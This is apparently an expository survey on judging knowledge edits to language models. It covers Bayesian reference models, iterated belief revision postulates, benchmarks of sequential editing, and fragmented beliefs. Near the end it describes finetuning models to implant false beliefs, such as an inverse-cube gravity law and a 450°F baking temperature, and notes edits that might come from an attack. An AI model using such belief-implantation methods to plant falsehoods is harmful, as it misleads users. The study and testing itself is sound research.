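Suppose there are only two schools, A and B. The corpus names Green's school 20 times, and it is always A. Of A's graduates, 70% are architects, compared with 10% of B's. Before any edit, the reference model's credence in school B is 1/22, or about 0.05, and its credence that Green is an architect is

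(21/22) · 0.7 + (1/22) · 0.1 ≈ 0.67

Now an edit moves Green to school B, with a weight of 1,000. The credence in school B becomes 1001/1022, or about 0.98, and the credence that he is an architect falls to

(21/1022) · 0.7 + (1001/1022) · 0.1 ≈ 0.11

Smaller weights have smaller effects:

| Weight of the edit | Credence in school B | Credence in "architect" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
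| 20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 398 | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.11 |

The smallest weight that raises the probability of school B to 0.95 is 398. Hase and colleagues define both this minimum weight and the fixed weight of 1,000, but all their reported results use the minimum.

The share of architects at each school stays fixed, as it would under Jeffrey conditioning. The reference model adds evidence about a fact that never changed, so it treats every edit as a correction. If the edit meant that Green had since left A for B, a method closer to imaging would be more suitable.

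### What the edits changed

Hase and colleagues generated 5,000 test cases, resetting the reference model after each one. Half of the edits repeat what the corpus supports and half contradict it. They edited the transformer with LoRA, a kind of finetuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. Each correction had rank 1, meaning that it is a product of two vectors, as in ROME.

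In the table, accuracy is the share of cases in which the transformer gives the answer that is most probable under the reference model. The error is the average difference between the two models' probabilities.

| Edits and facts tested | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All edits: the requested fact | 96% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| All edits: a possible dependent fact | 93% | 76% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
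| Edits that should change the dependent answer: the requested fact | 90% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Edits that should change the dependent answer: the dependent fact | 97% | 1% | 0.34 | 0.59 |

The transformer's score could have fallen from 97% to 1% even if it had kept all of its old answers, because the reference model's answers changed. In one case, an edit changed the writer Grace Stone Coates's university to San Salvador University. The reference model's most likely occupation for her changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the transformer's did not.

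The score for all edits greatly understates this failure. It fell only to 76%, so at most about a quarter of the edits can have required a new dependent answer. Accuracy on other subjects changed by no more than one percentage point, so a tester who measured only efficacy and locality would have rated the edits nearly perfect.

When an edit corrected a fact that the transformer had failed to memorize, accuracy on the other fact about that subject fell only from 100% to 97%, presumably because the corpus already supported the corrected fact, so the dependent answer didn't need to change.

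Hase and colleagues also checked whether the transformer's probabilities were consistent with each other. After an edit, it should give the same probability to "San Salvador University" as the end of the sentence about Coates and to "true" as a judgment of the full sentence. The average gap between these two probabilities rose from 0.40 to 0.52.

For a claim and its negation, the average error was 0.22 before editing and 0.23 after. A model that gave a credence of 0.6 to both a claim and its negation would have an error of 0.2. The error stayed at 0.34 for "and" and 0.21 for "or". These two tests assume that the combined claims are independent. The laws of probability don't require this, but the program paired the claims at random, so the assumption is usually reasonable. Most of the incoherence was therefore there before the edit, as was some of the error in the dependent facts.

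The experiment is limited to one editing method and a tiny transformer. Hase and colleagues say a larger transformer might do better, since theirs never seems to have learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean. Another limit is that they gave the reference model the dependencies between relations, whereas the transformer had to learn them from the text.

The transformer may not have learned at all that occupations depend on schools. The corpus gives each person's occupation about ten times, so the transformer could predict the text well by memorizing each one. In that case, the edit had no learned connection to work through. A tester could check this by adding people to the corpus with a school but no occupation, and seeing whether the unedited transformer predicts their occupations from their schools.

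### Comparing a model with its own earlier credences

A tester who doesn't want to build a reference model can compare the edited model with its earlier self. If an agent learns e by conditioning, then its new credence in any q should equal its old credence in q given e:

P_after(q) = P_before(q | e)

In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) tested this on small T5 language models that they trained from scratch. The artificial language they used can only express the order of 200 items, in sentences such as "a comes before b". To measure a model's credence in q given e, they put e in front of q, masked the word for "before" or "after" in q, and read off the model's probability for the missing word.

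The training texts came from 15 simulated authors, each with consistent beliefs, but the trained models were inconsistent, and some violated more than 15% of the transitivity rules they were tested on. An earlier study, *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, attributes this to models combining the authors' beliefs by something like a separate vote on each sentence. For example, if three authors order three items as abc, bca and cab, then two put a before b, two put b before c, and two put c before a, so the majority's order is circular even though each author's order is consistent.

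Betz and Richardson then taught each model a sentence that contradicted something all of its authors had agreed on. They compared several ways of doing so:

| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Only the new sentence | The model's credences became incoherent and its beliefs inconsistent |
| The new sentence, attached to beliefs recorded before the change | The model lost nearly all its information, and the measures of transitivity violations more than quadrupled |
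| Texts the model keeps generating from its strong beliefs, with the new sentence in some of the prompts | The model accepted the sentence, stayed about as coherent as before, and moved towards its earlier conditional credences |

Ordinary fact edits are most like the first row. The last method works because the model repeatedly writes out what follows from its current beliefs and trains on the result, so the new sentence can gradually affect other beliefs. Even so, the models were "at most, noisy Bayesian agents". Part of the agreement came from changes in their credences given e, which conditioning should not change. Models with similar starting points also sometimes responded very differently.

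This test doesn't require anyone to choose a prior for the model, but it can't detect a bad prior. If a model predicted before the edit that moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome would make the tower shorter, the model would pass by lowering its estimate of the tower's height after the edit. A test against a reference model fitted to the evidence would count the lower estimate as a mistake.

### Larger models

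Researchers have since run related tests on larger models, mostly by putting evidence in the prompt instead of editing the weights. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested pretrained models with up to about 15 billion parameters. In one example, a speaker who likes "social observers" names a favourite novelist, who might be Jane Austen or Shakespeare. By Bayes' theorem, the log odds of Austen against Shakespeare should change by

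log [ P(evidence | Austen) / P(evidence | Shakespeare) ]

Imran and colleagues took every probability in this comparison from the model itself, so this is another test of self-consistency. The correlation between the expected and actual changes was 0.66 for a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters and 0.74 for one with 8 billion. However, every model changed its credences too little, and correlation doesn't measure the size of the changes. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the actual changes in log odds were about 0.46 times the expected ones, so evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 10 multiplied them by about 2.9.

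*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compared seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, against an outside reference as evidence arrived over many turns. In the simplest task, a model receives 100 flips of a biased coin, one at a time, and predicts the next flip after each. The correct probability of heads is (1 + heads) / (2 + flips), the formula from the school example with two possible objects. Smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5. Larger models distinguished the coins better but often gave probabilities near 0 or 1 when the reference probability was still moderate.

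This seems to conflict with the finding that models update too little. One possible reason is that Imran and colleagues tested models that had only been pretrained, while Samanta and colleagues tested models trained to follow instructions, and such training can make models overconfident. The two studies also used very different kinds of evidence.

Another *BayesBench* task resembles the problem of schools and jobs. A model receives 50 film ratings from one user, infers which of four types the user belongs to, and predicts the user's rating of another film. The table gives the average distance between the model's probabilities and the reference, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap).

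| Model | Distance for the user's type | Distance for the new rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 61 | 28 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 45 | 53 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 61 | 37 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 47 | 66 |

The larger models were better at identifying the type but further from the reference in predicting the rating. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because the prompt gave only each type's average rating for a film, while the reference used the full distribution of ratings. But when Samanta and colleagues added the type a model had ranked most likely to the prompt, several models predicted the rating more accurately. So these models had sometimes inferred a useful fact and then failed to use it. An edited model might similarly accept a new school but fail to use it to predict the job.

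Tests on larger models with edited weights don't yet have such an exact standard. Slocum and colleagues, for example, had no correct probabilities to compare with their edited models' rough estimates. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence* (Anand, 2026) tested how edited 7-billion-parameter models weigh documents about facts that nobody had edited. After 1,000 edits by one LoRA method, a Qwen model scored exactly as before on the MMLU exam questions. But its preference between its own answer and a contradicting document varied 36% less from fact to fact, and its confidence became a worse guide to whether it had chosen correctly. Random weight changes of about the same size did little harm. Editing can therefore damage how a model handles evidence in general, though the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a single edit.

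Models can also learn to follow a Bayesian reference more closely. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) reports that finetuning on an ideal Bayesian model's outputs made flight recommendations nearly Bayesian, while finetuning on the true answers did not. An editor could try something similar by training a model on both the new fact and the reference's credences about dependent facts, but would need a reference they trust.

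### Choosing the reference

One objection is that a Bayesian reference still requires somebody to choose a prior and a set of dependencies, just as AGM theory requires somebody to choose an ordering of beliefs.

The prior can matter a great deal. If the school example had 100 possible schools instead of two, the reference model would start with 100 imaginary observations, one for each school, and the 20 real ones would raise its credence in school A to only 21/120, or 0.175. Suppose that 10% of graduates are architects at every school except A. The credence that Green is an architect would then be about 0.2 before the edit with weight 1,000 and 0.11 after it. With two schools, it was 0.67 before the same edit. If each imaginary observation counted for only 0.01 of a real one, the credence in school A would be back at 0.95.

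The choice of dependencies matters even more. Hase and colleagues' reference model predicts a person's job from their school alone, so the ten sentences about Coates's own occupation count only as evidence about what graduates of that school do. Another Bayesian could treat the school as weak evidence and the sentences about Coates as direct evidence.

Suppose seven of ten sentences call Green an architect, and his school counts for as much as two more sentences. The credence that he is an architect is then (2 × 0.7 + 7)/12 = 0.70 if he went to A and (2 × 0.1 + 7)/12 = 0.60 if he went to B. "Architect" is still the most likely answer after the edit, so a model that kept its old answer would be right. Many of the answers that produced the 1% score might be correct by this standard.

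For the artificial corpus, we have good reason to prefer the original reference, because the program drew jobs from the school's distribution regardless of the person. The experiment therefore shows that the edited transformer missed consequences that hold in that artificial world. For real people, the other reference is often more sensible. If we have read ten times that somebody is an architect, learning that we were wrong about their school shouldn't make us stop believing it.

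*LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* reports that language models often did better on the task when they used evidence in a non-Bayesian way than with exact Bayesian updates. According to the paper, this suggests that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are wrong. An edited model may therefore be correct where it differs from a Bayesian reference that has bad assumptions.

Agreement with the reference does not show how a model reached its answers. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) accepts that trained models can match Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks, but denies that this makes gradient training a form of conditioning. An edit that passes on the tested questions could still fail on others.

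A tester can rely less on any one reference by building several, with different but defensible assumptions, and requiring the edited model to match only what they agree on. After the edit to Green's school, the two references above give credences of about 0.11 and 0.60 in "architect", too far apart to set a single target. But both are lower than before the edit, so the tester can count a rise in the model's credence as a mistake.

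For the Eiffel Tower, the references may differ even on the direction in which a credence should change. The credence that the tower was built for the Paris fair falls if the edit is a correction but not if it is an update, so the editor still has to choose between these readings first.

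## Judging a series of edits

A model in use may need thousands of edits, and some will overrule earlier ones. Suppose an editor changes the Eiffel Tower's location in the model to Rome, then to Milan, and finally back to Paris. We want to know what the model should believe at the end, and whether the two abandoned edits should leave any trace.

### Why the AGM postulates are not enough

The eight AGM postulates constrain how two successive edits relate only when the edits are compatible. Making them one after the other must then give the same beliefs as making both at once. If the second edit contradicts the result of the first, the postulates apply only to each revision separately.

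The postulates constrain what the agent believes next, but not the ordering of worlds behind those beliefs. After the Rome edit, the agent can adopt any new ordering in which the worlds it now considers possible come first. It could then respond to the Milan edit by concluding that the tower is ten metres tall, even if neither edit alone would have changed its belief about the height.

Darwiche and Pearl (1997) argued in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* that the AGM postulates are too weak to preserve an agent's conditional beliefs, meaning what it would believe if it learned something further. They added four postulates, in which K stands for an epistemic state (a belief set together with an ordering of worlds) and "=" means that two states contain the same beliefs.

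| Postulate | In words | What revising by p does to the ordering |
|---|---|---|
| DP1: if q implies p, then (K∗p)∗q = K∗q | If the later sentence implies the earlier one, the earlier one makes no difference. | Worlds where p is true keep their order among themselves. |
| DP2: if q implies ¬p, then (K∗p)∗q = K∗q | If the later sentence contradicts the earlier one, the earlier one makes no difference. | Worlds where p is false keep their order among themselves. |
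| DP3: if p ∈ K∗q, then p ∈ (K∗p)∗q | If q alone would make the agent believe p, it still does after the agent has learned p. | If a p-world was nearer than a ¬p-world, it stays nearer. |
| DP4: if ¬p ∉ K∗q, then ¬p ∉ (K∗p)∗q | If q alone would not make the agent reject p, it still doesn't after the agent has learned p. | If a p-world was at least as near as a ¬p-world, it stays at least as near. |

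As Aravanis explains, each postulate corresponds to the condition on the ordering beside it.

These postulates exclude the amnesic agent, which the AGM postulates allow. If that agent learns that the tower is in Rome and then that it is in Paris, it keeps only the second fact and its consequences. If it had learned only that the tower is in Paris, which it already believed, it would have lost nothing. Because the two results differ, the agent violates DP2.

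### Rome, then Milan, then Paris

Three well-known methods satisfy all four postulates. Natural revision moves the nearest worlds where the new sentence is true to the front and leaves the rest of the ordering alone. Lexicographic revision puts every world where the new sentence is true ahead of every world where it is false. Restrained revision works like natural revision, but also breaks ties in the rest of the ordering in favour of the new sentence. *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (2011) describes restrained revision as natural revision preceded by a "backwards revision", which breaks the ties.

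To compare them, let P, R and M be worlds where the tower is open to visitors and is in Paris, Rome or Milan, respectively. Let P′, R′ and M′ be the same worlds but with the tower closed. Suppose the model starts with the order P, P′, R = M, R′ = M′, nearest first, where "=" marks a tie. It believes that the tower is in Paris and open, and it would sooner believe that the tower has closed than that the tower is in Italy.

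| Method | After "Rome" | After "Milan" | After "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | R, P, P′, M, R′ = M′ | M, R, P, P′, R′ = M′ | P, M, R, P′, R′ = M′ |
| Restrained | R, P, P′, M, R′, M′ | M, R, P, P′, R′, M′ | P, M, R, P′, R′, M′ |
| Lexicographic | R, R′, P, P′, M, M′ | M, M′, R, R′, P, P′ | P, P′, M, M′, R, R′ |

All three methods end with the original beliefs, as DP2 requires, but none restores the original ordering. If the edited model then learned that the tower isn't in Paris, it would place the tower in Milan, whereas the unedited model would have had no preference between Rome and Milan. The postulates need epistemic states because two models with the same belief set can respond differently to new information.

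The methods differ in what else they keep. Suppose that after all three edits the model learns that the tower is closed and not in Paris. Under lexicographic revision, it concludes that the tower is in Milan, following the more recent of the two Italian edits. Under restrained revision, it concludes that the tower is in Rome, because the Rome edit broke the tie between R′ and M′ in Rome's favor and the Milan edit could not reverse that. Under natural revision, it has no preference between Rome and Milan.

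The methods differ in a more practical way if, after the Milan edit, the model learns only that the tower is closed. Lexicographic revision keeps the tower in Milan. The other two methods put it back in Paris, because P′ is the nearest world where the tower is closed. An editor wouldn't want ordinary news about opening hours to undo an authorized edit, so lexicographic revision seems the better standard here. A tester can check whether an edit survives by giving the edited model mildly surprising news about the subject and then asking for the edited fact again.

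### Tests for overruled and repeated edits

DP2 gives a test that needs no answer key:

1. Edit one copy of the model with "the tower is in Rome" and then with "the tower is in Berlin".
2. Edit a fresh copy with "the tower is in Berlin" alone.
3. Ask both copies the same long list of questions and count the disagreements.

A series of edits is easier to judge when the second city is in another country. After a move from Rome to Milan, the answer "Italy" could be a correct inference or a leftover from the Rome edit, but after a move from Rome to Berlin it can only be a leftover.

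The test for DP1 is similar. One copy receives "the tower is in Rome" and then "the tower is in Rome and open on Mondays", while the other receives only the longer sentence. Making the same edit twice is a special case, and the repetition should not change any belief. The model may reasonably raise its credence if the second edit reflects an independent report, since a Bayesian would count that as more evidence, but it should not do so if the editor merely ran the same request twice.

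As with Extensionality, the tester should also measure how often two copies disagree after identical edits. The edits must succeed too, because a method that never changes the model would pass both tests.

ROME should do fairly well when one edit overrules another about the same subject. Because it keeps one table entry per subject, the Berlin edit completely cancels the Rome edit if the search finds the same output vector it would have found in the unedited model. It may find a slightly different one because it starts from the edited model.

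DP2 also provides a test for accumulated damage. If the model believes that the tower is in Paris, editing its location to Rome and then back to Paris should leave every belief as it was. The same is true of the next fact, so a thousand such pairs of edits should leave the model's answers unchanged. Since the two requests in each pair cancel out, any difference comes from the editing method.

DP3 and DP4 are weaker. Suppose that the Rome edit alone leaves the model with no belief about whether the tower is open on Mondays. If one edit makes the model believe that the tower is open on Mondays and the next makes it believe that the tower is in Rome, DP4 only prevents it from believing that the tower is closed on Mondays. The second edit may still remove the first belief. A stronger condition requires the model to keep that belief. Restrained and lexicographic revision meet this condition, but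 natural revision doesn't, so *Admissible and Restrained Revision* excludes natural revision from its class of admissible methods.

### When an earlier edit should leave a trace

DP2 is the most disputed of the four postulates. A standard counterexample concerns a circuit with an adder and a multiplier. We know nothing about the circuit until somebody tells us that both parts work. Then we learn that the adder is broken. This contradicts the first report, so DP2 requires us to believe only what we would have believed if we had heard the second report alone. We must then stop believing that the multiplier works, although nobody has questioned it.

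The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gave a similar case with coins in two rooms, A and B. Two witnesses report that both coins landed heads. Two other witnesses, who are more reliable, then report that both landed tails. Finally, a fifth witness, the most reliable, reports that the coin in room A landed heads. Under DP2, we go back to believing that both coins landed heads, even though the most reliable report we have about the coin in room B is still that it landed tails.

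In other cases DP2 gives the right answer. Liberatore's *Iterated belief revision* (2025) describes a hunter who hears from a postman that there is a red bird in a thicket. If the hunter then finds no bird there, he should also give up the belief that it is red. This case differs because the colour depended on the bird being there, whereas the multiplier doesn't depend on the adder. According to *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery*, the same intuition underlies DP2 and Recovery, so it isn't surprising that both are controversial.

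An editor can avoid much of the problem by making independent claims in separate requests. If "the tower is in Rome" and "the Louvre is closed on Fridays" are separate edits, a later edit that returns the tower to Paris contradicts only the first, and lexicographic revision keeps the second. Long event descriptions and background stories are riskier because they combine many claims. An editor who overrules one should specify which of its claims to keep.

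An earlier edit should also leave a trace when the edits are updates. If workers moved the tower to Rome in 2026 and back to Paris in 2030, the model should retain the fact that the tower was in Rome during those years. Once we add dates, "in Rome in 2028" and "in Paris in 2031" don't contradict each other, so DP2 doesn't apply to them.

If the earlier edit was a typing error or an attack, the editor will want to remove every trace of it, which another edit may not do. Liberatore points out that lexicographic revision can never make two unequally ranked worlds equal, so in our example no further edits of that kind could restore the original tie between Rome and Milan. It is safer to go back to a copy of the model saved before the bad edit and repeat the good edits made since.

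### What studies of long series measure

Studies of sequential editing, also called lifelong editing, mostly test whether the model still gives the answers that earlier edits were meant to produce and whether it has kept its general abilities. *HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines "Edited Retention" as the average of the efficacy and paraphrase scores for the earliest edits in a series. The paper's method, also called HiEdit, trains one network to choose which layers to change for each fact and another to produce the changes. It alters only half of the candidate layers per edit.

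They made 8,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, one at a time, using facts from zsRE:

| Method | Requested answers | Retention of early edits | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 36.6 | 38.3 | 38.6 |
| ROME | 3.3 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 16.2 | 9.1 | 3.9 |
| RLEdit | 81.4 | 70.7 | 42.7 |
| HiEdit | 82.1 | 75.2 | 48.4 |

The unedited model scores 38.3 on the early edits, so AlphaEdit's 9.1 indicates severe damage as well as forgetting. The last column measures correct answers, so it can rise after editing. It doesn't measure how many answers stayed the same.

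Retention scores also depend on the scoring method. On CounterFact, ordinary finetuning scored 62.8 for retention and HiEdit scored 58.2. When Wang and colleagues required the new answer to be the model's top choice, finetuning's score fell to 0.03 and HiEdit's to 23.05.

In longer tests with up to 20,000 edits, models edited with the older methods declined sharply in general ability after about 5,000 edits. Models edited with HiEdit stayed close to the unedited model on most tasks after 10,000 edits and still performed well at 20,000.

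*More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines why some recent methods survive such long series. These methods share a step called lifelong normalization. For each edit, they calculate a gradient, which indicates how a layer's output should change, then subtract the running average over all edits so far and rescale the result. This removes the direction the edits share, so they don't keep pushing the weights the same way. Combined with a penalty on large updates, it makes the changes for unrelated facts nearly perpendicular, so they interfere less.

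StableEdit gave the requested answer for 90.6% of 20,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 0.1% for MEMIT. After 500,000 edits from another dataset, WikiBigEdit, it scored 72.4%. General ability stayed close to the original model's through 30,000 edits. In a test on Mistral-7B, removing normalization from StableEdit lowered efficacy from 78.9% to 39.1%, the same score as the unedited model, so the edits had hardly any effect without it.

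AlphaEdit scored 86.1% in the same 20,000-edit test, far above its 16.2% in the HiEdit study. One likely reason is that Ma and colleagues edited 100 facts at a time, so they changed the weights 200 times, compared with 8,000 in the HiEdit study. Testers should therefore report both the number of facts edited and the number of times the weights were changed.

Ma and colleagues also found that early edits made later ones *more* successful by improving the running averages. This complicates the test for DP2, because a copy with two edits might differ from a copy with one simply because its averages are better. Both copies should therefore start with the same averages from a set of practice edits.

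Models forget less over a short series of edits. In *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), accuracy on the first of five edited facts fell only from 55.0% to 53.5% by the end of the series. With unlearning, which tries to remove facts, accuracy on the first fact fell from 54.2% to 27.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

All these retention scores assume that the earlier edits should still hold. If a later edit overrules one, keeping the old answer is a failure. If later edits overrule 100 of the first 1,000, a perfect model would give the requested answer for only 900 of them and score 90% on retention, while a model that still gave all 1,000 old answers would score 100%. The tester should exclude overruled edits from the retention score and count separately how often the model still gives the overruled answers or their consequences, such as the tower's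 old country.

General ability is worth measuring too, but a model can keep its exam scores while mixing up the tower's last three locations.

### Revision over a conversation

The same problem arises when new information comes in the prompt, and researchers have tested overruled information directly in that setting. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) introduced BeliefTrack, which has two tasks. In one, the model sees triples of numbers, each labeled as fitting or not fitting a hidden rule, and lists the rules that are still possible. In the other, it reads measurements from a circuit and lists the possible faults. A program calculates the correct list after every turn.

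Sometimes a correction replaces an earlier piece of evidence. Suppose the possible rules are "the numbers ascend" and "the sum is over 10", and the model is given evidence that (3, 8, 1) doesn't fit. That excludes the sum rule. If a correction then states that the triple does fit, the model must restore the sum rule and exclude the ascending rule. The correct list of possible rules is the one the model would have reached from the corrected evidence alone, which is the same idea as DP2. A model that stored only its current list couldn't work out the correct one, so it needs to store the evidence as well.

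BeliefTrack measures three kinds of failure. The table gives the failure rates of Qwen3.5-9B on the task with number rules, where a case counts as a failure if the model gets it wrong in any of three attempts:

| Failure | Original model | With instructions for tracking beliefs | After training on number rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes its list after redundant evidence | 47.0% | 49.0% | 6.0% |
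| Doesn't revise correctly after a correction | 60.0% | 69.0% | 8.0% |
| Goes wrong when irrelevant text appears | 83.7% | 81.4% | 18.6% |

The training used reinforcement learning and gave a higher reward the more the model's list overlapped with the correct one. It reduced failure rates by an average of 70.9% across the models and tasks. Training on number rules also helped with circuits, so the models learned more than the rules of one task.

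Without this training, models failed more often when the correction came long after the mistake. Xu and colleagues also asked models to rank all the possibilities. When a correction restored a possibility, the models often still ranked it near the bottom. The overruled evidence still affected the ranking, which was undesirable in this case.

*ReviseQA*, a 2025 benchmark by Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona, adds or removes facts and rules at each turn of a logic problem. It reports that models often fail to stay logically consistent as the premises change. This agrees with *AGM-Bench*'s finding that models hold on to retracted information over repeated revisions. However, removing a premise is a contraction, so DP1–DP4 don't directly apply to turns that remove one. If someone withdraws the claim that the tower is in Rome and doesn't name another city, the model should go back to "Paris" only if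 its other premises support that.

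## Judging an edited model that contradicts itself

An edited model may answer "Rome" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is, then direct a visitor to the tower from Bir-Hakeim, a metro station in Paris. By the standards of the AGM model, this is a serious failure, because a belief set that contains both "the tower is in Rome" and "the tower is not in Rome" contains every sentence. The first sentence implies that the tower is in Rome or the moon is made of cheese. Combined with the second, that implies that the moon is made of cheese. The same argument works for any other sentence.

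People contradict themselves too, and we don't conclude that they believe everything. Some philosophers explain this by saying that a mind can hold several bodies of belief, called fragments. Each fragment is consistent and guides what the person does in some contexts but not others.

### Lewis's street and railway

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), Lewis uses himself as the example. He used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs can't all be true. He says one fragment of his beliefs included the street's direction, another included the railway's, and both included the belief that the two were parallel. When he put the fragments together, he concluded that the street and the railway both run northeast–southwest.

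Suppose the fragments are B₁ to Bₙ. Lewis counts a sentence as believed if at least one fragment implies it, so the person's beliefs are

Cn(B₁) ∪ … ∪ Cn(Bₙ)

A single belief set would instead be Cn(B₁ ∪ … ∪ Bₙ), which contains every sentence if the fragments contradict each other. When the fragments are kept separate, the argument about the moon fails because it needs one premise from each. The edited model still believes whatever follows from any one of its beliefs, but it may not believe what follows from two together, even their conjunction. For example, it can believe that the tower is in Rome and believe that it is in Paris without believing that it is in both.

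This suggests a weaker standard than the Consistency postulate. A model is context-relatively consistent if we can sort the contexts in which people use it into a few groups, so that its beliefs within each group are consistent. For the tower, a tester might find this:

| Context | City | Country | River nearby | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | Rome | Italy | Tiber | The edit worked |
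| Directions | Paris | France | Seine | The edit had no effect |
| Travel articles | Rome | France | Seine | The model's answers are inconsistent |

If the first two rows covered all the model's contexts, the model would be context-relatively consistent. The edit would fail Success for directions, but the tester could still check Closure and Consistency separately in each context. The travel articles are a worse failure because the model combines the new city with the old country in one context.

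### Access to information

Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, argues that a single inconsistent set of beliefs, even one that doesn't imply everything, fails to capture how people like Lewis behave. We can imagine Lewis pointing north correctly by one consistent map when he was on the street and by a different one when he was on the train, but he didn't act as if Princeton had an impossible geometry.

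In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) describe a person's beliefs with a table that lists what information is available for each task. They give the example of a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat man without a beard. A second witness does the reverse. Both witnesses believe that the man had a beard and that he didn't, so to tell them apart we also need to know which belief each one uses for which task.

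Sometimes information is available for one task but missing for another, rather than contradictory. In Elga and Rayo's example, Jack can give his neighbour's apartment number when he hears her name, but can't give her name when he hears the number.

A person can also use two fragments at the same time. Egan adapts a case from Robert Stalnaker in which a chess player makes expert moves while giving his friends sincere but terrible chess advice. So we can't always sort fragments by time or place, and may have to sort them by task.

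Egan notes that new evidence often reaches only some fragments. During a power cut, a friend of his gave up on the television and went upstairs to check his email on a computer that needed the same electricity. If every fragment absorbed all new evidence, fragments would gradually become more alike, and it would be hard to explain how they arose. So when an edited model answers one kind of question correctly, that is only weak evidence that it will answer other kinds correctly.

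### Fragments, failed retrieval or no belief

There are at least three possible explanations for a model that says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome but gives directions to it through Paris. The model may have two fragments of belief, one that places the tower in Rome and another that places it in Paris. It may believe only that the tower is in Rome, but fail to retrieve that belief when giving directions and fall back on familiar phrases about Paris. Or it may have no belief about where the tower is, and its answer may depend on the wording of the prompt, perhaps because it is simulating different authors.

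Each pair of explanations makes different predictions:

| Explanations to separate | Test | Expected results |
|---|---|---|
| Two fragments or failed retrieval | While the model is giving directions, ask for the tower's country and the river nearby, then give a hint that names no city | With two fragments, it answers "France" and "the Seine" and keeps to them. With failed retrieval, the hint brings back "Rome". |
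| Failed retrieval or no belief | Let the model reason for longer before it answers | With failed retrieval, "Rome" becomes more common and later answers build on it. With no belief, the answers don't settle. |
| Two fragments or no belief | Reword the questions, and vary the language and format | With two fragments, answers agree within each group of contexts. With no belief, they vary within groups too. |

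The tester can also put both cities in one prompt and ask which is right. If the model had only failed to retrieve "Rome", it should now choose Rome, as people can recognize a name they couldn't recall. If it has two fragments, its choice should depend on whether the surrounding text is about trivia or directions. If it has no belief, its choice may depend on an irrelevant detail, such as which city comes first.

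None of these tests is decisive alone. For example, long reasoning might bring two fragments together, and the model would then have to give up one of its answers, as Lewis did.

### Edits that models repeat but don't choose

In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) made 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each of three methods, using facts from zsRE. They asked the model each question without answer options, then gave it a prompt with both its original answer and the new one and had it choose. Some tests added a third option for being uncertain.

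| Method | Gives the new answer to an open question | Chooses the new answer from the options |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% |

For at least 30.6% of the edits made with RLEdit, the model must have given the new answer but failed to choose it. Gu and colleagues call this "surface compliance" and conclude that the edit hasn't really changed the model's memory.

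That is one possibility, but the model could also have one fragment for open questions and another for multiple choice. The test can't distinguish these explanations because switching to multiple choice also shows the model both answers. A tester could separate the two changes by mentioning both answers before asking an open question, or by asking a multiple-choice question that includes the new answer but not the old one.

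Gu and colleagues also added passages that supported one of the answers. When the passage came from the unedited model and supported its old answer, the model edited with AlphaEdit chose the new answer only 5.9% of the time, compared with 14.0% for the unedited model with the same kind of passage. It can be reasonable to change an answer after reading new evidence, but it is odd that the edited model chose the new answer less often than the unedited one.

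Another test replaced each new answer with a false one and then repeated the original edit. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the original edit's answer 79.4% of the time after the first edit and 56.8% after the repeat. Under the Darwiche–Pearl postulates, the intervening false edit should have made no difference.

### The inverse-cube model

Slocum and colleagues found a clearer contradiction in a model they finetuned on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used this law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it.

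This looks like two fragments of belief, one for solving problems and one for criticism. But the model could also believe the true law and fail to retrieve it when solving problems, or it could be treating the false law as the premise of an exercise, as a physics student does with a frictionless surface. To find out, a tester could ask the model to check the formula in its own solution, or to solve a problem straight after its critique. If it criticizes the law and then uses it again, failed retrieval is a poor explanation, because the true law is already in the conversation.

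Another of their examples shows what a more unified belief looks like. They implanted in Qwen3-32B the claim that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. In its reasoning, the model mentioned both temperatures, described 350°F as common advice, and still chose 450°F. This is only one transcript, but it fits the earlier finding that longer reasoning hardly changed this model's implanted beliefs.

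### Formats and languages

Even unedited models can store the same content separately. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, trained models on text written in up to eight artificial codes. The codes were copies of one vocabulary with no symbols in common, so a model could in principle learn everything once and use it in all of them. But a 42-million-parameter model trained on eight codes needed five times as many training steps to reach a given accuracy as a model trained on one code.

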